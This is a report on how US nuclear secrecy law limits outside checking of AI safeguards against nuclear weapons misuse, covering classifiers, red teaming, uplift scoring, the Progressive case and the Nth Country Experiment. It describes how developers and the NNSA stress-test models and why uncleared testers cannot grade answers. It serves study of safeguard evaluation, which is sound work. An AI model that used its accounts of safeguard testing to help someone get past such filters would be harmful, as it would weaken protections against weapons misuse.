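# Nuclear secrecy and the independent checking of AI safeguards against nuclear weapons misuse

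## What is being protected, and who can check it

AI developers restrict what chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will tell users about nuclear weapons. The large language models behind these chatbots were trained on huge amounts of text, including a good deal of nuclear physics and engineering. Developers say the restrictions keep their models from helping anyone build a weapon. Few people can check this claim, because much of the knowledge a tester would need is secret under US law, and the people allowed to see it mostly work for the government or its contractors.

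In August 2025, Anthropic announced an automatic filter, developed with US government nuclear experts, that had caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries in a preliminary test without raising a false alarm. Suppose a university physicist wants to check this result but has no clearance, the official permission to see the classified information a person's work requires. Anthropic described the test but published neither the questions (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) nor the government's list of warning signs behind them. With both, she could repeat the count, but she still could not tell whether the questions resemble what a weapon builder would ask. That depends on which technical details matter most, and the government keeps those details secret. If she worked some of them out on her own, US law might treat her notes as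 secret too.

### Safeguards and tests

A misuse safeguard is a measure that a developer takes to stop people from using a model to do harm. The most basic is training the model to refuse. The developer shows it many harmful requests and rewards replies that decline them, until the model also declines similar requests that were not in the training set. The developer can also add a classifier, a separate AI system that reads a conversation and labels it concerning or benign. Anthropic compares this to a spam filter sorting email. If the label is concerning, the developer can block the reply, or let it through and pass the conversation on for review. Developers can also monitor accounts over a longer period. Staff and software look across many conversations for patterns that can't be seen in any single message, and the developer can close the account.

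The 2025 filter is a classifier, a term unrelated to classification, which in this field means an official decision that information is secret. Before Anthropic could build the classifier, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, had to write its warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. AI safeguards, which involve no inspectors or accounting for uranium, also differ from what nuclear specialists call safeguards. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines nuclear safeguards as measures that deter the spread of weapons by detecting early any misuse of nuclear material or technology.

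In an evaluation, testers give a model a fixed set of tasks and grade its output against reference answers, which they already know to be correct. Some evaluations measure what a model could do without safeguards, and others measure how well the safeguards work. Anthropic separated the two in its September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release. Testers used Claude Mythos 5.1, which has no safeguards, to measure underlying ability, and Claude Fable 5.1, which has them, to measure what the public would encounter. The 94.8% figure is a safeguard result. It is a detection rate, the share of concerning conversations that a classifier flags. It means little without the false positive rate, the share of benign conversations that the classifier flags by mistake, because a classifier could reach a perfect detection rate by flagging every conversation, which would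 make it useless for telling concerning conversations from benign ones.

In red teaming, which is less scripted, experts attack the system as a hostile user might and see what they can get out of it. They usually want to measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do with other sources. Anthropic's biology and chemistry red teamers score uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. A model that explained nuclear fission at the level of an encyclopedia would score 0 on such a scale, however alarming the transcript looked. To give a higher score, a grader has to know what the open literature lacks, which for nuclear weapons requires knowing what is secret.

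### The parties

AI developers build the models and the safeguards, hold the records of what users ask, and can change a filter at any time. Anthropic has disclosed more about testing its models for nuclear risks than its competitors, so a good deal of the available evidence concerns Claude.

Experts at the NNSA, part of the US Department of Energy (DOE), know what a working weapon requires, so they have the knowledge needed to check a model's answers. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. In its work with Anthropic, the same agency attacked the models, wrote the list of risk indicators (the topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is about making a weapon), and confirmed that the classifier's labels matched the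 expected ones. Scientists at the DOE's national laboratories helped to develop the classifier. The laboratories are also customers, and Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, a weapons design laboratory with nearly 10,000 staff, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's general testing body for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It chairs the TRAINS taskforce, in which agencies pool their expertise on security risks, including nuclear and radiological ones. The DOE and ten of its laboratories were founding members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI also has agreements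 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and will do so in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Some of its other work is public, including assessments listed by NIST of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring.

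The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic planned to share its method with other developers through the Forum, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. The Forum also runs its own nuclear workstream, for which it held a series of workshops with AI and nuclear security experts in 2025.

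Most outside researchers, whether in universities, think tanks, nonprofits or private firms, have no security clearance. Those who do may be able to check a result, but they cannot show the public how they checked it. The subjects outsiders can test openly tend to be far from weapon design. For instance, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark, built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, to compare how models answer nuclear policy questions.

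### Why nuclear weapons differ from biological ones

The basic physics of a nuclear weapon has been in textbooks for decades, but the law puts the engineering detail in a special category of secret called Restricted Data. Neither is of much use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make and which governments guard heavily. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), which draws on the 2025 workshops, concludes that a malicious actor's main bottleneck is access to material, not hazardous knowledge, so it may make more sense to stress-test the security of nuclear sites than the abilities of AI models.

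The Forum's second reason for looking at sites was that its experts found it hard to make progress on weapons knowledge without classified information. It studied theft and sabotage instead, which is a sensible choice for an industry body but does not answer the physicist's question.

The bottleneck probably makes the nuclear filter close to unimportant for a small group with no material. The argument is weaker for a state that already has a nuclear programme, or for anyone who has stolen material, because design help is most useful to people who already have material. The bottleneck argument also separates knowledge from material too sharply, since producing the material takes expertise, and the law restricts part of that expertise as well.

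Restricting materials is less of an obstacle to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, because pathogens reproduce and no government controls the world's supply of them. Lack of expertise is a greater obstacle. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing new chemical and biological weapons. A model that could stand in for an expert would therefore remove more of the protection than it would in the nuclear case.

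Biology is also much easier to test in the open, since much of the relevant science is published. Anthropic's September 2026 card contains scoring scales, the spread of expert ratings, and a genetic sequence design task that the company benchmarked against 57 human participants. Readers can object to the particulars, and some have. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological), an outside review, examines the company's reasoning and urges it to develop new tests with third parties and enlarge its trials with human participants.

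Nothing comparable exists for nuclear weapons. The summary of findings in the same card has entries for chemical and biological risks and for autonomy, but none for nuclear risks. Seven months earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 included a summary headed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but all the tests described in that summary were in biology. The company added that it had a limited understanding of the threat actors and the relevant capabilities, partly because of "information access restrictions".

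### Chronology

- **April 2024:** The NNSA starts red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic believes to be the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment (Axios).
- **August 2024:** Anthropic and OpenAI agree to let the AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release (Axios).
- **October 2024:** President Biden calls on the DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings (Axios).
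- **20 November 2024:** The AI Safety Institute sets up the TRAINS taskforce (NIST).
- **February 2025:** The NNSA's pilot, by now testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaches its planned end; the two sides go on working together (Axios; Anthropic).
- **June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-establishes the AI Safety Institute as CAISI (NIST).
- **21 August 2025:** Anthropic announces the nuclear classifier, already running on part of Claude's traffic (Axios).
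- **30 January 2026:** The Frontier Model Forum publishes its findings on nuclear security (Frontier Model Forum).
- **27 February 2026:** President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over military use, as Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026).
- **May 2026:** CAISI announces its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Nextgov).
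- **June 2026:** The White House orders secret government tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, though not of their nuclear ones, as described in Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).
- **30 June 2026:** NNSA (2026) announces a cloud computing system for Secret/Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services.
- **3 December 2026:** Scale AI introduces its public benchmark on nuclear policy (Scale AI).

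### Verification and trust

The physicist could have two worries about the 94.8% figure, and evidence that settles one may not help with the other. The first is that the filter may not perform as Anthropic reported. Verifying this depends on who may see the test questions, run the filter, or at least speak to someone who has. Secrecy makes this hard but perhaps not impossible, since people can sometimes check a result without learning everything that went into it.

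She may also doubt the filter's definition of danger. The NNSA chose the risk indicators, and Anthropic generated its test questions from examples that the NNSA supplied. A high score therefore shows that the classifier agrees with the NNSA. If the list omitted some dangerous line of questioning, the classifier could let it through and still score 95%, because the test would omit it as well. Repeating the count would not show her what share of truly dangerous requests the indicators describe, which only someone who knows the secrets independently of the list could judge.

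So outsiders have to rely on the people who define the danger. Even if those people are honest, they might be mistaken or have reasons to draw the line in a particular place. The Federation of American Scientists has objected to a similar arrangement in the 2026 order on cyber capabilities, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party equipped to catch errors. The nuclear arrangement also depends on good relations between a company and a government, which can break down. A week after the February 2026 order, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The statement left open whether the nuclear tests of Claude would continue.

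## How US law makes nuclear design knowledge secret

A physicist's own notes can be secret under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The original bill was fairly liberal towards scientific research. In February 1946, while Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and a section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The Act created a category called Restricted Data. Information in this category is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, a doctrine known as "born secret".

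### What counts as Restricted Data

The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* lists the three parts of that term's definition. The first covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The second covers data on the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The third covers data on the use of that material to produce energy and, read literally, would include data on every power reactor in the country. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or moves it to another category.

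The government has released most of what the third part covers. Under 10 CFR Part 1045 (eCFR, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*), the DOE currently presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors (apart from uranium enrichment) and general descriptions of how nuclear material is made are unclassified. It presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired weapons, and details of critical steps in producing nuclear material are secret. These presumptions are only starting points for deciding whether a particular fact is secret. The DOE also publishes a guide to sensitive subject areas, *RD FRD Subject Area Indicators* (2018), which is separate from the NNSA's risk indicators for AI conversations.

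Most other US secrets, such as diplomatic cables, fall under Executive Order 13526 (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*). Under the order, an official has to decide that the information needs protection, and the government has to own it, control it or have had it produced. Information can be Restricted Data without meeting either condition. Restricted Data also never becomes public automatically with age, unlike many other secrets. "Formerly Restricted Data", a category mostly about the military use of weapons, is classified too, despite its name.

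The regulation is milder than the doctrine's name suggests. New information within the definition is presumed secret only until the DOE's Director of Classification decides whether to classify it, and the Director may do so only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the country's defence and security. If private people generate the information without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make the decision personally and in writing, and the DOE must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. The regulation does not specify the status of private work before that decision.

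### Penalties and intent

The penalties depend heavily on what a person intended or had reason to believe. The table combines offences from the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Disclosure of Restricted Data*.

| Who | Act | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
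| Anyone | Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Anyone | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Current or former federal employees, contractors and licensees, and the staff of contractors and licensees | Communicating Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data and that the person is unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

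The last offence carries a small penalty but is much easier to commit, because the offender need not have any harm or foreign nation in mind. It covers contractors of any federal agency, which would include several AI developers and probably a physicist whose university holds a federal contract. It also applies to anyone who conspires to communicate or receive the data.

None of these offences punishes a person merely for having Restricted Data, but other laws can apply, including the Espionage Act, which covers information relating to the national defence. The government can also act before any disclosure, because the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the Atomic Energy Act or any regulation issued under it. A breach of a DOE rule could therefore lead to a court order even without the intent needed for a serious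 criminal charge.

### How information stops being secret

The DOE must declassify Restricted Data once it determines that publication would pose no undue risk, according to the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*. The Defense Department must also agree if the information is mainly about the military use of weapons, and the President settles any disagreement.

Part 1045 lists seven considerations, including whether publication would help another country or a terrorist group develop a weapon, whether it would benefit public discussion, and whether the information is already so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that keeping it secret would damage the system's credibility. The Director cannot classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Officials also may not use secrecy to hide violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain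 competition. Nevertheless, in POGO's *Concerned Groups Highlight Problems with DOE's Treatment of Political Scientist* (2014), several groups alleged that the department was using classification to retaliate against contractors whose opinions it disliked.

Anyone can write to the DOE to propose that it declassify information, but the proposal must describe that information, which is difficult for an outsider who does not know what it is. Only people who already have access can file a formal challenge, which comes with deadlines and a right of appeal. A leak does not automatically declassify information, but if the leak is authoritative or credible, the department must consider declassifying it.

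The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May, would have made the regulation, Part 1045, expire after five years unless the Secretary extended it. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after adverse comments, but an identical proposal was still pending then, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Expiry would remove some of the limits on the department, including the ban on using secrecy to avoid embarrassment and the rule that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify private work. The secrets would remain protected, because the Act defines them and sets the penalties.

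### Why testers cannot simply ask an expert

Even if the physicist builds her test of AI nuclear safeguards entirely from library books, it could still be secret, because the DOE can classify a combination of unclassified facts. Part 1045 allows this by association, when two or more facts combined in a specific way make a classified statement. It also allows it by compilation, when the selection, arrangement or completeness of a large collection adds enough value to justify secrecy. The regulation doesn't specify how many facts make a collection too large.

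Compilation is a problem for a good evaluation because a tester would want questions that cover every important step, with reference answers sorted by topic and checked for errors. Such a document is much more useful than the scattered papers behind it. If the DOE classified the evaluation by compilation, the tester could not publish a version with the secret paragraphs removed, because the rules do not allow anyone to mark individual portions of such a document as secret or unclassified.

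She might ask a friend with a clearance to check the answers instead, but the friend is subject to the Department of Energy's "no comment" policy. Bulletin GEN-16, *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on the classification status or technical accuracy of such information when it appears in public sources. It defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate the information, or confirm that it is classified or accurate.

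The bulletin allows cleared staff to read public documents and to collect them on general subjects such as uranium centrifuges. They may not compile a collection made up only of documents that contain secrets, or add notes confirming that a sensitive passage is correct. They may discuss a specific fact if they know it is unclassified. But if they corrected nine of a model's answers and went silent on the tenth, the silence would hint that the tenth touched on something classified. The Department of Energy warns staff about this risk and suggests a stock reply for the whole subject, such as "We do not comment on this type of information." As a result, the people best able to grade a model's answers for an outside tester will often have to refuse to grade any of them.

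Even with a clearance, a person needs a reason to see the particular information, known as a need to know. For military staff and defence contractors, for instance, the law requires both a finding that access will not endanger security and a certification that their duties require the data. A cleared engineer at an AI company who works on something else has no right to see the nuclear safeguard tests. Agencies must limit even the unclassified topics in DOE classification guides to people with a need to know. Testers in other countries face a further barrier, because the Act bars the exchange of Restricted Data with other nations except under authorised cooperation agreements.

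### Information that is unclassified but still controlled

The US government also restricts the circulation of some unclassified information, including a category called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, Congress directed the department to protect sensitive information about its defence programmes in much the same way as the law protects security information about commercial nuclear plants. The category covers security measures at nuclear sites and the design of some production facilities. It can also cover weapon design information that the department has declassified, so declassified information is not always public.

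Recipients of this material need a work-related reason to have it, but not a clearance. They are usually US citizens working for the federal government or its contractors. Other people can apply to the DOE for limited access. The physicist could perhaps use it in a government-sponsored project, but she could not put it in a public benchmark.

Under Part 810 of the same title of federal regulations, which covers exports, people and companies in the US need the Energy Secretary's authorisation to give certain unclassified nuclear technology or assistance to foreign recipients. A standing authorisation covers much ordinary reactor technology for many countries, while enrichment and reprocessing generally need specific permission. Sharing technology with a foreign colleague in the US can also count as an export, which matters to AI developers with international staff. Part 810 exempts publicly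 available information and the results of fundamental research, so a test built from published papers would normally be exempt, although it could still contain Restricted Data.

### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 the government tried to use the Act against people who had never had access to government secrets. The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, had commissioned a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to investigate the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. Morland, who had little scientific training, used public sources and interviews to put together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He also got a member of Congress to send the DOE questions about plutonium production, and the department responded by classifying the letter.

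Officials met the editors on 2 March 1979 and told them the article contained Restricted Data. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's background could have uncovered such an important secret. The government offered to rewrite the article without the sensitive parts, but the magazine refused. The court temporarily barred publication on 9 March, according to the trial judge, Warren, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

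Both sides then filed sworn statements from experts. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government, even though its atomic energy agency had persuaded Scientific American to burn 3,000 copies of an issue containing one of his articles in 1950. Physicists supporting The Progressive swore that an informed reader could get the essential ideas from published work. The government treated parts of these statements as Restricted Data too, and the court sealed those parts, so the public could not read all the evidence on whether the ideas were already available.

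The court held one public hearing and one closed hearing. Morland and the editors could not attend the closed hearing because they had refused security clearances, which would have limited what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended, but could not tell their clients what they had heard.

Judge Warren ruled for the government on 28 March. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but that it might help a medium-sized country to develop a hydrogen bomb faster, which an AI tester would call a finding of uplift. He feared that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*. The injunction covered any information in the article that the Secretary of Energy had designated as Restricted Data. It was one of the few US court orders to stop the publication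 of a story, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the information in the article. The government then dropped its case as moot. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and The Progressive ran the article in November.

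The government withdrew its case before an appeal court decided whether applying the born secret doctrine to private citizens violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judge Warren had stopped publication even though the author had used public sources. His ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court, and nobody knows whether it would have survived an appeal.

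### When an AI model works out the secret

A language model could in principle do what Morland did, much faster and for anyone who asked. Suppose a model combined public papers into a correct design detail that the government keeps secret. The Act's definition does not depend on who or what produced the data, and Part 1045 defines information as facts, data or knowledge, regardless of the medium. On the plain wording, the model's answer falls within the definition, as it would if a physicist had worked it out by hand. Even a partly wrong answer might qualify, since the definition does not require the data to be accurate.

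No court appears to have applied the Act to a model's output, and it is unclear when such an output would become secret. Under the born secret doctrine, it would be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen. But if the conversation was private, under Part 1045 only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify the output, and only in writing. A user could argue that the output was not secret until that written decision. The government could reply that the decision only confirms a status the Act had already created, and that a regulation cannot narrow the Act. The user's reading would give ordinary people some way of knowing when they are holding a secret, but the government's fits the statute better.

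It is also unclear who generated the information in an AI model's output. The regulation refers to information privately generated by "persons in the United States", and its definition of a person includes companies but not software. A court might treat the user as the author and the model as a tool, or decide that the developer also helped generate the information.

Someone who stumbles on such an answer and reads it has probably committed none of the offences in the table, because acquiring or keeping Restricted Data is a crime only with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Passing it on is riskier. In 1979 Warren accepted that publishing the article would meet the Act's "reason to believe" standard, so a user who posted an apparently working design detail online could not count on good intentions as a defence. A user who asked the model for the secret on behalf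 of a foreign government would face up to life in prison.

The main question for the developer is whether it "communicates" Restricted Data each time its model gives such an answer. Even if it does, the serious offences require intent or reason to believe that someone will use the data for harm or to help a foreign nation. A company would have a good defence if it had no idea its model could produce the answer, and a weaker one if it had been warned and carried on. Such a warning might also expose a federal contractor to the lesser offence, which requires only reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient is unauthorised.

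The Atomic Energy Act covers documents, instruments and information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. Someone might argue that this includes an open-weight release if the model can derive a secret, because the model then incorporates it. Nothing in the Act clearly rules out that argument, but it seems too broad, since a good physicist with a good physics library could also derive the secret.

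The physicist has another problem if she saves the transcript for her research. Part 1045 requires anyone who has material that may contain Restricted Data, with or without a clearance, to have the DOE review it before public release. Until the review, she is supposed to protect the transcript at the highest classification level that might apply, which is hardly possible without access to a classified facility. Administrative penalties such as suspension or dismissal would have little effect on someone the government does not employ, but a court order against publication would affect her.

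If she submits the transcript, the no-comment policy allows officials to tell her, as the submitter, the result of the review. She could then learn that she has Restricted Data on her laptop, and she could no longer plausibly say that she had no reason to believe it. If she does not submit it, she has to judge for herself whether it "potentially" contains secrets she has never seen. The cautious course is to keep the transcript private, even from colleagues, and take legal advice before submitting or publishing anything, but this makes it hard for other researchers to check her findings.

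Scholars disagree about how likely an AI model is to reveal secret information by combining public papers. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Forbidden Science*, compare this to the way analysts can piece together a classified capability from harmless documents. They argue that models tend to generalise and leave out technical details, so search engines may be the greater risk. But their experiments mostly concerned controlled drugs, not weapons, and used models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models are much better at technical work, so these findings offer little reassurance now.

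If models can reliably derive a secret, that could also become an argument for declassifying it. The DOE must consider whether information is readily apparent to knowledgeable observers, and a fact that any subscriber can get from a chatbot may seem to qualify. Officials must also consider whether the fact would help a terrorist group or a hostile state, and they could argue that it still would. Part 1045 does not rank these considerations.

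The constitutional argument is also unresolved. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects text people create with a language model, but gives the model itself no speech rights. They examine proposals to require government approval before developers release AI models, and proposals to classify AI research. They see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classification, but expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. Such a ban is presumptively unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. If courts applied the same test to the physicist's transcript, the government would have to show that publishing it would cause that kind of harm. Warren found that the hydrogen bomb article met the test, partly because of evidence the public was not allowed to see.

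## What researchers without clearance can and cannot test

Suppose the physicist accepts the legal risk and tests a chatbot using only public sources. She first needs a threat model, an account of who might misuse the chatbot and how. Then she writes questions, collects reference answers, grades the chatbot's answers, sets a threshold for what counts as dangerous, and publishes the result. Secrecy makes every stage harder, especially grading.

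### An evaluation, stage by stage

Amazon has published one of the few evaluations with a nuclear part that outsiders can follow from beginning to end. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, some with help from an unreleased model and others with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. In the nuclear part, which had 135 participants, the model gave no material uplift. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for existing plans that participants revised.

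Each nuclear participant played a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000 to spend, who wanted to acquire enough material for one weapon and take it across a border. The participants did not design a weapon. Amazon's earlier nuclear tests had a similar focus. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, started those tests with exercises about non-state groups acquiring or using illicit material.

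Researchers without clearance can write a threat model about smuggling because courts and journalists have described real cases. A threat model for weapon design should concentrate on the steps where people would fail without help. Physicists without clearance can guess at these steps from histories of the first weapons programmes, but the government does not reveal which of the difficulties those programmes faced still matter.

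This also makes it hard to choose questions. She can easily write hundreds about reactors, radiation and fission, as other researchers have done for benchmarks of competence in nuclear science such as *NuclearQAv2* (2026). A model that scores badly on such questions would probably be a poor assistant to a weapon builder. But a high score reveals little, because a model needs the same knowledge to help an engineering student. Questions closer to weapon design are more informative, but she is less able to answer them herself.

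A researcher without clearance can take reference answers to ordinary physics questions from textbooks and published measurements. Where public accounts of a weapon detail disagree, she has no authoritative source to settle the matter. She could treat the most common account as correct, but if it is wrong, her test would reward a model for repeating the mistake.

In Amazon's study, 11 technical experts graded the nuclear plans. Each had an advanced degree in the field, expertise in nuclear weapons, or decades of technical work at reactors. Experts on terrorism and organised crime also graded the plans. They don't need to know how a weapon works to judge whether a smuggler is likely to get caught.

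Amazon also had public cases on which to base a threshold. The researchers found 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat nuclear material. Authorities had recovered the material in 19 of them, so the researchers used the remaining 17% as a rough real-world success rate. Technical experts gave the model-assisted plans an average 8% chance of working and operational experts gave them 14%, so the model stayed below the threshold. The 17% figure is crude because it leaves out thefts that nobody noticed, but readers can see how it was derived and dispute it. To set a similar threshold for weapon design, the physicist would need to know how far past attempts got and what stopped them, and governments keep most of that secret.

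Finally, a researcher without clearance may need government review before publishing her report, and even if there is no legal obstacle, she might not want to print the questions that produced the most alarming answers. Researchers who test models for dangerous knowledge often withhold their prompts for this reason, but then nobody else can repeat the test.

### Why grading is the hardest stage

When a model answers a question about weapon design, a physicist without clearance can see that it did not refuse. She can check the arithmetic and units, and notice if the answer contradicts itself or basic physics, but she can't tell whether the advice would work. An answer with an error that would delay a weapon builder by years would do no harm, but it could look as convincing to her as a correct answer, which would be a serious failure of the safeguards.

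A researcher without clearance could ask several experts to grade an answer and average their grades. If none of them knows the secret, their agreement shows only that the answer sounds right to people with similar training. If one does know, the "no comment" policy prevents that person from grading it honestly.

Another AI model could do the grading, as it can in some biology benchmarks. One is BioLP-Bench, which Amazon used in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). Its grading model works from a rubric, which someone who knows the subject has to write. Without a rubric, the physicist would be relying on a grading model that is itself unchecked.

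A researcher without clearance might also try to work out the right answer herself. A good physicist with enough time could do this, and a US weapons laboratory once had three physicists do it. But any correct answer would be Restricted Data, and she would still need someone to confirm it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s US officials worried about which country would be next to get nuclear weapons, and called this the "Nth country" problem. Lawrence Livermore, then called the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, decided to find out how hard it would be for such a country to design a weapon without access to secrets. In May 1964 it gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that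 publishes declassified documents, compiled an account of the project from the surviving reports.

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) gives the experiment's rules. The physicists had to design an explosive with a "militarily significant yield", using only unclassified information. They could assume that any material was available in any shape, so they did not have to work out how to obtain or machine it. If they needed a calculation or an experiment, they described exactly what they wanted, and laboratory staff supplied the result using only unclassified techniques.

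None of the three had worked on weapons, but the laboratory gave them high-level clearances. Their work would be classified from the moment they produced it, so they needed clearance to see it themselves.

The laboratory took great care to keep its experts from giving anything away. All communication about the substance of the work was in writing, to avoid security leaks such as "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*). Staff answered only the question asked. The 1969 report compares this to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

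The physicists still picked up some hints, and they recorded them. In 1965 a secretary hurried round their building collecting seminar notices that someone had sent out before they were declassified. The physicists concluded that the seminar's subject must be important to the laboratory. Today's "no comment" policy guards against the same kind of leak.

The physicists submitted their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They believed it was good enough not to need a test explosion. Two Livermore weapons scientists examined it with computer codes that the physicists did not have. In their critique, they disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". The laboratory nevertheless judged the experiment a success. Dobson said that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the reports, told the physicists that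 the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

Accounts differ on when the physicists learned that their design would work. The 1969 report states that they received the results of a hypothetical test in April 1967, when the laboratory also gave them a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". The National Security Archive places the news after their final briefing, which would be 1968 or later. In either case, three years of study had taught them enough to produce a working design but not enough to be sure that it worked. The people who could tell them had classified computer codes and long experience of real weapons.

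Outsiders still cannot check the laboratory's verdict. When the briefings took place, the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and that they had succeeded. In the versions released since then, the DOE has removed the main conclusions, most of the design, and the bibliography. The department therefore treats even a list of library books as secret if it shows which ones were useful. A researcher who compiled a good set of references for testing chatbots might produce a similar list.

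Public information does not enable just anyone to design a nuclear weapon. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore hired selectively, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They could also use the laboratory's computers and support staff, and they never had to make any plutonium.

The experiment still provides a useful baseline for thinking about uplift. By 1967, very able people could design a weapon from public sources in about three person-years, with no help from AI. For people like them, a chatbot could mainly save time. It might make more difference to less able people, who would otherwise fail. Measuring either effect directly would require repeating the experiment with a chatbot. The physicist could not do that from her university, because the participants and judges would again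 need clearance.

### OpenAI's nuclear tests

The most detailed nuclear evaluation that a developer has published without using secrets is still the one in OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1, an early reasoning model. In the section on radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI said that it had not used any classified information or Restricted Data, and that this limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development. It said a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the DOE.

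OpenAI ran three tests. In the main one, nine specialists with experience in industry and government held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The specialists had first passed a 20-question quiz on the company's four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical). They then rated how much the model could help develop a weapon. The final ratings were low for 32 conversations and medium for 10. Four conversations were first rated high, but additional experts reviewed them and lowered the ratings to low or medium.

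The second test had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on topics relevant to stopping the spread of weapons. The third asked about expert knowledge and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people pick up on the job), and drew on unclassified but potentially sensitive material. OpenAI concluded that the version with safeguards could not meaningfully assist in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon, and repeated that there were limits on what it could test.

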